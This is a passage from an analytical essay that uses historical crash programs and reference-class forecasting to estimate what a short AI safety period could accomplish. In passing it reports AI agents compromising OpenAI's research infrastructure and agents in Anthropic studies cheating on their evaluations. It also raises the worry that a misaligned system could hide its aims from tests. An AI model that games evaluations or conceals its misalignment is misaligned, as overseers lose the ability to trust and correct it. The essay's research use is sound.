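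The most serious limit of weighting is that cases can affect one another. One patient's operation seldom changes the next patient's chances, but Gilboa and colleagues point out that each war changes the chance of another, because governments draw lessons from it and achieve or abandon their goals. They know of no satisfactory way to assign objective probabilities in such a situation. Crash programs also affect one another. The American bomb gave Soviet physicists a design to copy and Stalin a reason to hurry. Dividing weight among related programs corrects for their shared causes, but not for the effect of one program on the next one's odds.

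### How well these methods forecast

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) tested whether listing and rating analogies improves forecasts by asking experts to predict how eight real conflicts would end. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telephone company and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. The researchers disguised the conflicts, discarded the answers of experts who recognized them, and offered three to six possible outcomes for each.

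Some experts simply made a prediction. Others had to describe as many similar conflicts as they could, list the similarities and differences, rate each conflict's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and say which of the possible outcomes it implied. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar, under a rule they had fixed beforehand. They also tried other ways of using the same answers:

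| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 42% |
| Outcome of each expert's closest analogy | 46% |
| The same, if the expert gave two or more analogies | 56% |
| The same, if the expert also had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |
| Outcome with the most analogies, all experts pooled | 40% |
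| Pooled analogies weighted by similarity, three versions | 39–40% |

The closest-analogy rule beat unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. It also beat the experts' own later forecasts, partly because experts sometimes ignored their analogies. In 22 cases an expert's prediction contradicted the outcomes of their own analogies. Only 25 percent of those predictions were right, while the rule would have been right in 45 percent of the cases. Neither long experience nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped.

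Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the 60 percent figure is based on 23 forecasts. Experts who can think of several cases from their own lives may also be better forecasters for other reasons. Still, the last two rows of the table are a reason not to spend weeks fine-tuning weights. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies, weighting them by similarity did no better than counting them equally.

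Relying on one close analogy can go badly wrong, even though it worked well in this experiment. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency, when considering an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, chose the British port of Milford Haven as the best comparison and stopped looking for others. Critics observed in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

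The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The team members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The man's answer was useful partly because it included the teams that gave up.

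In reference class forecasting, the forecaster collects data on similar past projects instead of relying on memory, works out how far they overran their plans, and lengthens the new plan to match. In *Delusions of Success*, Voth, Moseley and Hawpe applied this method to 116 American defense programs that began between 1962 and 2012. About three-quarters were late, and the average overrun was 37.6 percent.

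Voth and colleagues' main illustration is the SM-6, a naval missile. In 2004 its managers planned to have it ready in 76 months. A curve fitted to the overruns of the 18 earlier missile programs then available for comparison would have given it an even chance of being ready within about 95 months and an 80 percent chance within about 124. It took 115 months. The reference class was clearly a better guide than the plan, but Voth and colleagues picked this example when they already knew the outcome. A proper test would forecast each of the 116 programs in turn, using only those that had finished before it started.

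Their data also suffer from survivorship bias. Voth and colleagues included only programs with both a planned and an actual date of readiness, which excludes any program that the Pentagon canceled before it was ready. Estimates of delay based on these data can therefore leave out the chance that a program will never finish. If the Pentagon had canceled six missile programs while 18 others finished, the chance that a new missile would be ready within 124 months would have been 60 percent instead of 80.

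Voth and colleagues build on an earlier study of 50 missile programs, in which researchers tested nine technical characteristics in many combinations and found no useful relationship with how long each stage took. Voth and colleagues therefore used every program they had data for, including old ones, because dropping programs that seem irrelevant can introduce the forecaster's biases. Features that look important may not predict anything, so a compiler without evidence for a feature should keep its effect on the weights small.

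None of these 116 programs can supply *p*(*m*) directly, since they ran under ordinary conditions. The fastest took 11 months.

### Arguments over the reference class

Every case belongs to many classes, whose success rates can differ widely. In 2020, for example, someone forecasting a COVID-19 vaccine would have found very different success rates for coronavirus vaccines and company-backed vaccines. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and usually regard it as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects the main rival accounts, including the one that treats probability as a personal degree of belief. Someone who relies on judgment instead of historical lists still has to decide which description of the case to judge by.

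Similarity weights replace the question of which class to use with the question of which similarities matter, so they don't remove the problem either. Gilboa and colleagues accept this but consider it progress, because data can help answer the second question. The gain is smaller for crash programs, where data are scarce. Whoever compiles the cases at least has to state the weights, and a critic can then change them.

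In a dispute, people tend to choose the reference class that suits them. An optimist about emergency AI safety work cites Apollo and the COVID-19 vaccines, a pessimist cites synthetic fuels and the War on Cancer, and each can claim that history supports them. Weighting the cases makes this easier. In the five-case example, an advocate could get a success rate as low as 12 percent or as high as 77 percent using only weights between 0.2 and 1.0, without changing any outcome.

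A stricter objection is that a months-long AI safety period has no reference class at all. The best evidence for base rates comes from repeated draws from the same source, as when someone uses how late Christmas presents were in previous years to predict how late they will be this year. Under a test some forecasters propose, an argument is an analogy and deserves less trust if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. AI safety would probably fail this test against any list of past programs. The list is still some evidence, but this is a reason to count it as fewer cases than its effective number when combining it with other evidence.

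Critics also object to the phrase "outside view." It originally meant setting aside a project's details and looking at statistics for similar projects, as Kahneman's colleague did. People who debate the future of AI now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. Reference classes have a good record in some settings, but that record doesn't support the other methods just because they share a name. The critics want people to drop the phrase and name the method they are using. Others reply that speakers usually make their meaning clear, and that saying "an outside view" would be enough, since there is never only one. The critics' advice is easy to follow in a written estimate, and readers who see the words "reference class" will ask which class was used and why.

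When several reference classes are reasonable, a compiler can average their estimates. If three classes give 10, 30 and 50 percent, the average is 30 percent, and the range from 10 to 50 shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of class. But averaging also assigns weights to the individual programs, and these can be odd. Suppose the classes contain 4, 10 and 20 programs, and the Manhattan Project is in all three. It then carries 13 percent of the total weight, eight times as much as a program that appears only in the largest class. A compiler who averages should calculate these weights and check whether they are defensible.

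The other response is to fix the weights in advance. Green and Armstrong did this with their rule for choosing an analogy. If they had tried all five rules first and reported the best, its score would have overstated how well it worked. Two people who disagree about crash programs can each write down their features and weights before anyone calculates a rate, then compute the estimate with each set. They may find that the two estimates differ little. In the five-case example, the choice between equal and unequal weights moved the estimate by six percentage points, while the 95 percent interval was about 70 points wide.

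### How weights can bring survivorship bias back

Weighting can bring survivorship bias back even when the compiler has found every failed program. Suppose a complete list has three successes and seven failures, so the true success rate is 30 percent. If the compiler gives the successes a likeness of 1.0 because they seem like natural models, and gives the failures 0.3, the weighted rate is 3/(3 + 2.1), or 59 percent. The ratio of the weights multiplies the odds of success exactly as *a*/*b* does in the selection formula, and giving a program a weight of zero has the same effect as never finding it.

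Weighting cases by their resemblance to a proposal can favor successes even when no one intends it. People know more about famous programs, so they notice more similarities to them. Proposals for AI safety make the problem worse by copying those programs. A plan modeled on the Manhattan Project will score high on likeness to it by design. The borrowed features must add weight to every program that had them, including those that failed.

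Vague features can also let knowledge of the outcome affect the weights. Raters who know that a program collapsed are likely to call its goal unclear and its management poor, and then to decide that it doesn't resemble the well-run effort they have in mind. It is safer to ask about facts that someone could have checked at launch, such as whether the sponsors had written down a goal that an outsider could verify, whether one person controlled the budget, and how many of the necessary staff were already on the payroll.

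Asking experts to recall similar cases, as Green and Armstrong did, has the same weakness, because people recall famous cases. Their method could be combined with a sampling frame, so that experts rate every program on a list someone else has drawn up instead of supplying their own examples.

Billot and colleagues need an extra assumption to rule out weights that depend on how a case ended. They assume that swapping the names of the outcomes throughout the data only swaps the resulting probabilities. Someone compiling cases can apply a version of this test to each one by asking, for example, whether Apollo 8 would have the same weight if it had failed to reach the moon. If it would not, the weight needs to change.

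Comparing the average weight of successes with that of failures also helps. In the five-case example, the successes average 0.65 and the failures 0.5, a ratio of 1.3. Multiplying the unweighted odds of 2 to 3 by 1.3 gives odds of 0.87, or a probability of 46 percent, so this gap accounts for the whole increase from 40 percent. Such a gap may be legitimate, for example if the target has a lot of groundwork behind it and programs with a lot of groundwork succeed more often. But the compiler should be able to name the feature that produced the gap and show that it was visible at launch.

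## Estimating what a months-long AI safety period could achieve

Safety work includes jobs as different as extending a monitoring program to more computers and working out how to control a system smarter than any person, so a single success rate for all of it would mean little. An estimator should split the work into types of task, then find precedents and calculate *p*(*m*) for each type. Four types cover most of what people hope to do in an AI safety period: deploying a method that already works, scaling up a tested prototype, choosing among known candidates, and discovering a new method.

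### Four tasks and their precedents

Apollo 8 is a good match for an AI company that extends a proven monitoring system to all its AI agents, because both involve deploying something that already works. NASA had the rocket and the crew when it approved the new flight plan 40 days before launch. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a recent case from AI, in which the company discovered in July 2026 that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, while it tightened security and widened its monitoring.

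Deployment can also be slow. Atabrine worked against malaria, but the Allies needed about two years to find the right dose and make soldiers take it. A company that has to persuade its rivals to adopt a safeguard faces much the same problem.

Scaling up a prototype might mean taking a technique that stops a small model from lying and making it work on the largest one. The closest historical match is the production of penicillin from mold. American manufacturers could supply more than 100,000 patients a month by June 1944, three years after Howard Florey came to the United States for help. The Soviet bomb took four years, even though the physicists had an American design to copy, and no successful program on Hymans's nuclear list took less than three years. The nuclear programs are imperfect matches because they had to build huge plants to make bomb fuel, whereas a safety technique is mostly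 software. The P-80 jet fighter took only 143 days, but that was the time to deliver one aircraft, not a fleet.

Finding out which of several published methods best reduces deception is a choice among known candidates. Operation Warp Speed made this kind of choice with vaccines and succeeded within a year. But the wartime malaria program found a better drug than Atabrine too late, and Japan's physicists chose a poor way to enrich uranium. Vaccine developers could learn from a trial within months whether vaccinated people fell ill less often, an advantage AI researchers often lack.

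The fourth task is to discover, for example, how to tell whether an AI system much smarter than people is hiding its aims. The wartime attempt to synthesize penicillin, the War on Cancer and the search for an AIDS vaccine resemble this task, and all missed their deadlines. The Manhattan Project is a poor match because physicists already knew most of the basic science when it began.

Most of the programs that succeeded within months finished, redirected or scaled up something already designed, such as Moderna's vaccine or the Saturn V rocket.

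### OpenAI's Superalignment team

AI safety has a failed program of its own. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* said the company would solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years." It announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured up to then.

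OpenAI's team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence. To trust such a system, the team would need to find a way to train it on tasks too hard for people to grade, search it for bad behavior and suspicious internal workings, and run a final test on models deliberately trained to misbehave. OpenAI defined success as producing evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

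The team no longer existed ten months later. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. One of them said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure, which might have meant 5 percent a year for four years or almost nothing until the fourth year. The company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips.

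Five sources told Kahn that the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever took no part in running the team after the vote and left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers had left by August, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns.

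Superalignment counts as a failure, but its research continued elsewhere. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as people would have to supervise superintelligence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) took up the same problem. Leike and Kirchner wrote the full study with three others, according to the references in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

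In the Anthropic study, a weak model taught a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the strong model was no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, each with a different starting hint, then worked for five days at a cost of about $18,000 and scored 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though it had not been developed on either. But it did not significantly improve results when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system.

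AI agents found a method in days, but it failed when Anthropic tried it at a larger scale. Anthropic cautions that it tested only one idea at that scale. Some of the agents also cheated. One ignored the teacher and told the strong model to give the most common answer, and another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

Superalignment should count as a crash program even though the exceptional resources didn't arrive, because OpenAI publicly promised them at the launch. Excluding the team because OpenAI broke that promise would mean using later events to decide what belongs on the list. The case is also direct evidence for Ajeya Cotra's worry about whether companies will really launch an emergency effort, since OpenAI announced one and appointed its chief scientist to lead it but didn't supply the promised computing power.

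### Which tasks are ready

More computing power would have helped the Superalignment team, but perhaps not enough to solve its problem in four years. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) judge whether a crash program is worth trying by whether its goal is on the "runway", meaning that the main theoretical breakthroughs have happened and the remaining questions are clear enough for a massive engineering effort to answer within a few years. Before then, money achieves little. In their example, the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on.

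They call the room for useful simultaneous work a problem's "surface area," and suggest six signs that it has become large enough:

- Researchers can list sub-problems that would add up to the goal if people solved them separately.
- They can estimate how much progress a given amount of money, data or computing power will buy.
- Progress depends more on things that money can buy than on rare insights.
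- Several approaches exist, so one failure doesn't stop the program.
- Tests give results quickly.
- Well-informed companies and governments act as if the goal is close, for example by seeking much larger budgets.

Levin and Maas wrote about building human-level AI, but the signs also apply to making it safe. Deploying a known safeguard shows nearly all of them, and so does choosing among candidate safeguards if a good test exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and flattery. Its methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the kind of misbehavior.

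Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods. Their proposals on deception closed 20 percent of the gap on average, compared with 85 percent for Claude. The comparison favors Claude because it could test an idea and try again, while the researchers could not.

Scaling looks more promising here than in the study of weak teachers. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, a weaker Claude model spent 60 hours correcting an early version of a stronger one that lacked most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that this closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version it released. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

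The discovery of new safety methods shows few of the signs that a crash program would succeed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how AI systems apply what they learned in training to new situations. He thinks such a theory is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. Feedback is also poor. Daniel Kokotajlo tells Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that a capable, misaligned system might recognize its own misalignment and hide it until hiding it no longer mattered. In that case, no quick test would show that a method had failed.

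Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They chose kinds of misbehavior that have public benchmarks partly because automated research can be dangerous where flawed human judgment lets mistakes through. According to another article on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, the bottleneck is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. That suggests designing evaluations in the months before the period begins, since a good one could reduce part of the discovery task to choosing among candidates.

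People can misjudge in both directions whether they are on the runway. The US defense research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at what people would now call human-level AI. Levin and Maas say the agency wrongly believed it was on the runway. They add that the possibility of a successful sprint deserves attention even if nine sprints are premature and only the tenth succeeds. That is sensible for governments worried about a rival's sprint, but a planner who relies on a sprint to make AI safe needs much better odds than one in ten.

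In 2020 Levin and Maas thought human-level AI was most likely not yet on the runway, partly because no AI lab had an annual budget of several billion dollars. Pachocki attributes most of the progress since then to greater computing power, which suggests the field was closer than its budgets implied. The behavior of companies and governments is probably the weakest of the six signs.

### Plans and deadlines in late 2026

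Judging by AI companies' own dates, a planner might need an estimate soon. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says it is plausible that the company's systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admits that it doesn't know how to get safely from there to AI that fully improves itself.

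Both companies intend to use AI for much of the safety work. Pachocki wants to build the automated researcher, work on alignment with it step by step, and slow down when confidence in safety falls behind. OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading their written reasoning, a method he reports is becoming less reliable. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that such plans face a dilemma, because checking everything the AI systems produce slows the work down, but without that checking, people hand the systems the power to take over.

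The Anthropic roadmap is unusually useful for estimation because the company set its goals before it knew how they would turn out. By October 19, 2026, six goals had been resolved in some way, and Anthropic had completed four of them: choosing two ambitious security projects, reporting on data retention, publishing a plan for policymakers, and building an automated system to attack its own safeguards. Anthropic finished the attack system early. The system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where people had taken weeks or months.

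Anthropic missed the May 15 deadline for its fifth goal, prototypes for the two security projects, and extended it to September 30. In October the company judged that it had broadly met this goal. It retired the sixth goal, the only one about alignment itself, while it considers which goals would be most useful. It had done much of the work for the sixth goal, but had tested its arguments for the models' alignment less extensively than it intended.

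Four out of six is a respectable record, though Anthropic scored itself and some of the goals were modest. The remaining dates are tight. By January 1, 2027, the company wants to keep comprehensive records of its AI development and have AI check them for signs of trouble. Its broad security upgrade is due on July 1, 2027, which could be several months after the automation the company describes.

Others want a longer period. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models become, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but warned that one proposed measure, how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, doesn't capture what it learns later. According to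 Patel, Paul Christiano wants labs to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He expects better grading of AI systems' work to help for the next few generations of models.

A slowdown doesn't automatically move resources to safety. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to this class of model fell by 59 percent in a week, but about 85 percent of the freed chips went to work on other models.

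Kokotajlo and his colleagues favor the longest delay. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. Asked why a few months wouldn't be enough for alignment, Kokotajlo replied, "When in history has it?" He expects researchers to have to stop several times, reassess and perhaps restart training, and these delays would add up. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did all the research. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a few years might be enough with a vast number of aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

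Time shortly before dangerous AI arrives may be more valuable than time now. The short post *Slowing AI* notes that researchers will then have stronger AI to help them and a clearer idea of what the dangerous systems look like. Companies also can't apply a costly safety method to a critical model until that model exists. These advantages help most with deployment and scaling. A team that starts looking for a new theory in the final months has the same tools but no time to try another approach if the first one fails.

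### A worked estimate

Each of the 18 programs listed below had a stated goal and a sponsor who, at launch, committed or publicly promised exceptional money, people or priority. The German uranium work and the 1984 hope for an AIDS vaccine don't meet these criteria, and neither do the goals on Anthropic's roadmap, which are a company's ordinary plans. Penicillin and malaria appear twice because those wartime efforts each involved two different tasks.

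| Task | Program | Months from authorization to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | OpenAI's tighter safeguards, 2026 | 0.5 |
| Deploy | Apollo 8's flight to the moon, 1968 | 1.3 |
| Deploy | Alaska Highway, 1942 | 7.7 |
| Deploy | Atabrine for Allied troops, 1942–44 | About 24 |
| Scale up | First P-80 jet fighter, 1943 | 4.7 |
| Scale up | Penicillin from mold, 1941–44 | About 35 |
| Scale up | Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–49 | 48 |
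| Scale up | Synthetic fuels, 1980–86 | Failed |
| Scale up | Iraq's centrifuges, 1990–91 | Failed (bombed after five months) |
| Choose | US COVID-19 vaccine, 2020–21 | 11 |
| Choose | Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | 42 |
| Choose | Better malaria drug than Atabrine, by 1945 | Failed |
| Choose | Japanese atomic bomb, 1943–45 | Failed |
| Discover | Synthetic penicillin, by 1945 | Failed |
| Discover | War on Cancer, 1971–76 | Failed |
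| Discover | Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–93 | Failed |
| Discover | US antiviral drug program, 2021–25 | Failed |
| Discover | Superalignment, 2023–24 | Failed |

The time measured for the vaccine ends when every American adult became eligible for it. "Failed" includes programs whose goal someone reached only after it had stopped mattering, as happened with the first full synthesis of penicillin in 1957.

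This list has no sampling frame and includes only programs that someone has written about, so it probably still has too few failures. Eight of the 18 programs are from the Second World War, so the list amounts to fewer than 18 independent cases. The calculation shows how the method works and roughly what range it gives. The programs and dates are real, but the inputs marked as illustrative are invented.

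Three of the 18 programs finished within six months (17 percent) and five within 12 (28 percent). With only four or five cases per task, it makes sense to pull each task's rate toward these overall rates, which here count for as much as two extra cases (an illustrative choice). Three of the four deployment programs finished within 12 months, so the estimate for deployment is

(3 + 2 × 0.28) / (4 + 2) = 59 percent

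The same calculation for each task gives:

| Task | Finished within 6 months | Finished within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a method that already works | 39% | 59% |
| Scale up a tested prototype | 19% | 22% |
| Choose among known candidates | 6% | 26% |
| Discover a method nobody has | 5% | 8% |
| Average | 17% | 29% |

A plan with one task of each kind would therefore be expected to finish about 0.7 of its four tasks in six months and 1.2 in 12. If the plan works only when all four are complete, its chance of success can't exceed the 8 percent chance for discovery. These figures also assume that someone launches the effort. If the chance of a real launch were 50 percent (an illustrative figure), the average chance of finishing a task would fall to about 9 percent in six months and 14 percent in 12.

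The uncertainty is large. The approximate 95 percent interval is 22 to 91 percent for deployment within 12 months and nearly zero to 35 percent for discovery.

None of the discovery programs on this list reached its goal in the time it had, including the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had ten years. Most never planned to finish in a year, so it may seem unfair to count them as failing to, but a longer deadline would not have produced any successes.

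### Which choices move the estimate

Each row of the next table changes one choice and leaves the others as they were. The figures are averages over the four tasks.

| Change | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 29% |
| **The list** | | |
| Leave out the nine programs that failed | 32% | 55% |
| Leave out OpenAI's safeguards | 12% | 25% |
| Leave out Superalignment | 18% | 30% |
| Leave out Iraq's centrifuges | 18% | 30% |
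| **The clock** | | |
| Start the vaccine's clock when scientists published the genome | 17% | 23% |
| Start penicillin's clock in June 1943, when mass output began | 17% | 34% |
| Lose the first five months of the period to delay (illustrative) | 6% | 17% |
| Require a fleet of P-80s instead of one aircraft | 12% | 24% |
| **The weights** | | |
| Count each failure four times, to stand in for missing ones (illustrative) | 12% | 19% |
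| Give the three computing programs double weight (illustrative) | 19% | 30% |
| Pull each rate toward 50 percent instead of the overall rate | 27% | 36% |
| **AI labor** | | |
| Make all work three times as fast (illustrative) | 29% | 40% |

Leaving out the failures changes the estimate most, raising it by 15 percentage points for a six-month period and 26 for a 12-month one. The 12-month estimate rises to 55 percent, close to the 58 percent that Patrick Collison's list would give. Leaving out the failures also removes every discovery program, so discovery gets the overall rate of the nine remaining programs, 56 percent, although the full list supports only 8 percent.

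For a 12-month period, the next factor is delay. A slow start that uses up five months leaves seven, and the estimate falls to 17 percent. A company could avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance what would trigger the effort and who would join it.

People argue about whether Superalignment was a crash program and whether to give more weight to programs that mainly involved computing, but each choice changes the estimate by only about one point. The difference between tasks is larger than any change in the table. The chance of success within 12 months is 59 percent for deployment and 8 percent for discovery, so two people who seem to disagree about history may have different tasks in mind.

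AI labor may shorten these durations, and the estimate accounts for this through *T*. If a program needs *L* months of work that AI can speed up by a factor of *s*, and *W* months of waiting that it can't shorten, then *T* = *L*/*s* + *W*. The last row of the table sets *s* at 3 and *W* at zero for every program, so a 12-month period counts as 36 months of historical effort.

That is a generous simplification, since training runs and decisions take time however many agents a company has. The speedup also differs between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of coding tasks on the software that runs its models. A careful estimate would use a separate *s* for each task.

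For discovery, even a large *s* changes little, because a program that never reached its goal has no duration to shorten. In the last row, the 12-month estimate for discovery rises only from 8 to 11 percent, entirely because the overall rate has gone up. Someone who believes that AI will find what people couldn't may be right, but needs evidence from AI research instead of crash programs. Researchers could gather some now with a test proposed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which gives agents the notes and code from partway through a completed research project and compares how they and people continue it.

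### A checklist for judging an estimate

Someone reading another person's estimate can ask these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What exactly must people finish, and is it deployment, scaling, choosing or discovery? Do the precedents match that task?
2. How many programs on the list failed? If none did, the list can show that speed is possible, but it can't supply a probability.
3. Did the compiler write the inclusion rule first, using only facts known at launch? Is there a list of excluded programs with reasons?
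4. Which events start and stop each clock? Does the estimate measure the AI safety period from the same kind of event?
5. What groundwork did the fastest programs inherit, and does the safety effort have anything comparable?
6. How does the estimate treat programs that their sponsors abandoned or that an outside event interrupted?
7. Is the success rate for single candidates or for whole programs? If it is for programs, could all the candidates fail for the same reason?
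8. How far does the answer move without its most influential case, or with different weights?
9. Where does faster AI labor enter? Does the estimate speed up waiting as well as work, and does the speedup come from tasks like the one in question?
10. Does the forecast allow for the chance that nobody launches the effort, or that the promised staff and computers never arrive?
11. How would anyone know that the safety work had succeeded, and could a deceptive AI system pass the same test?
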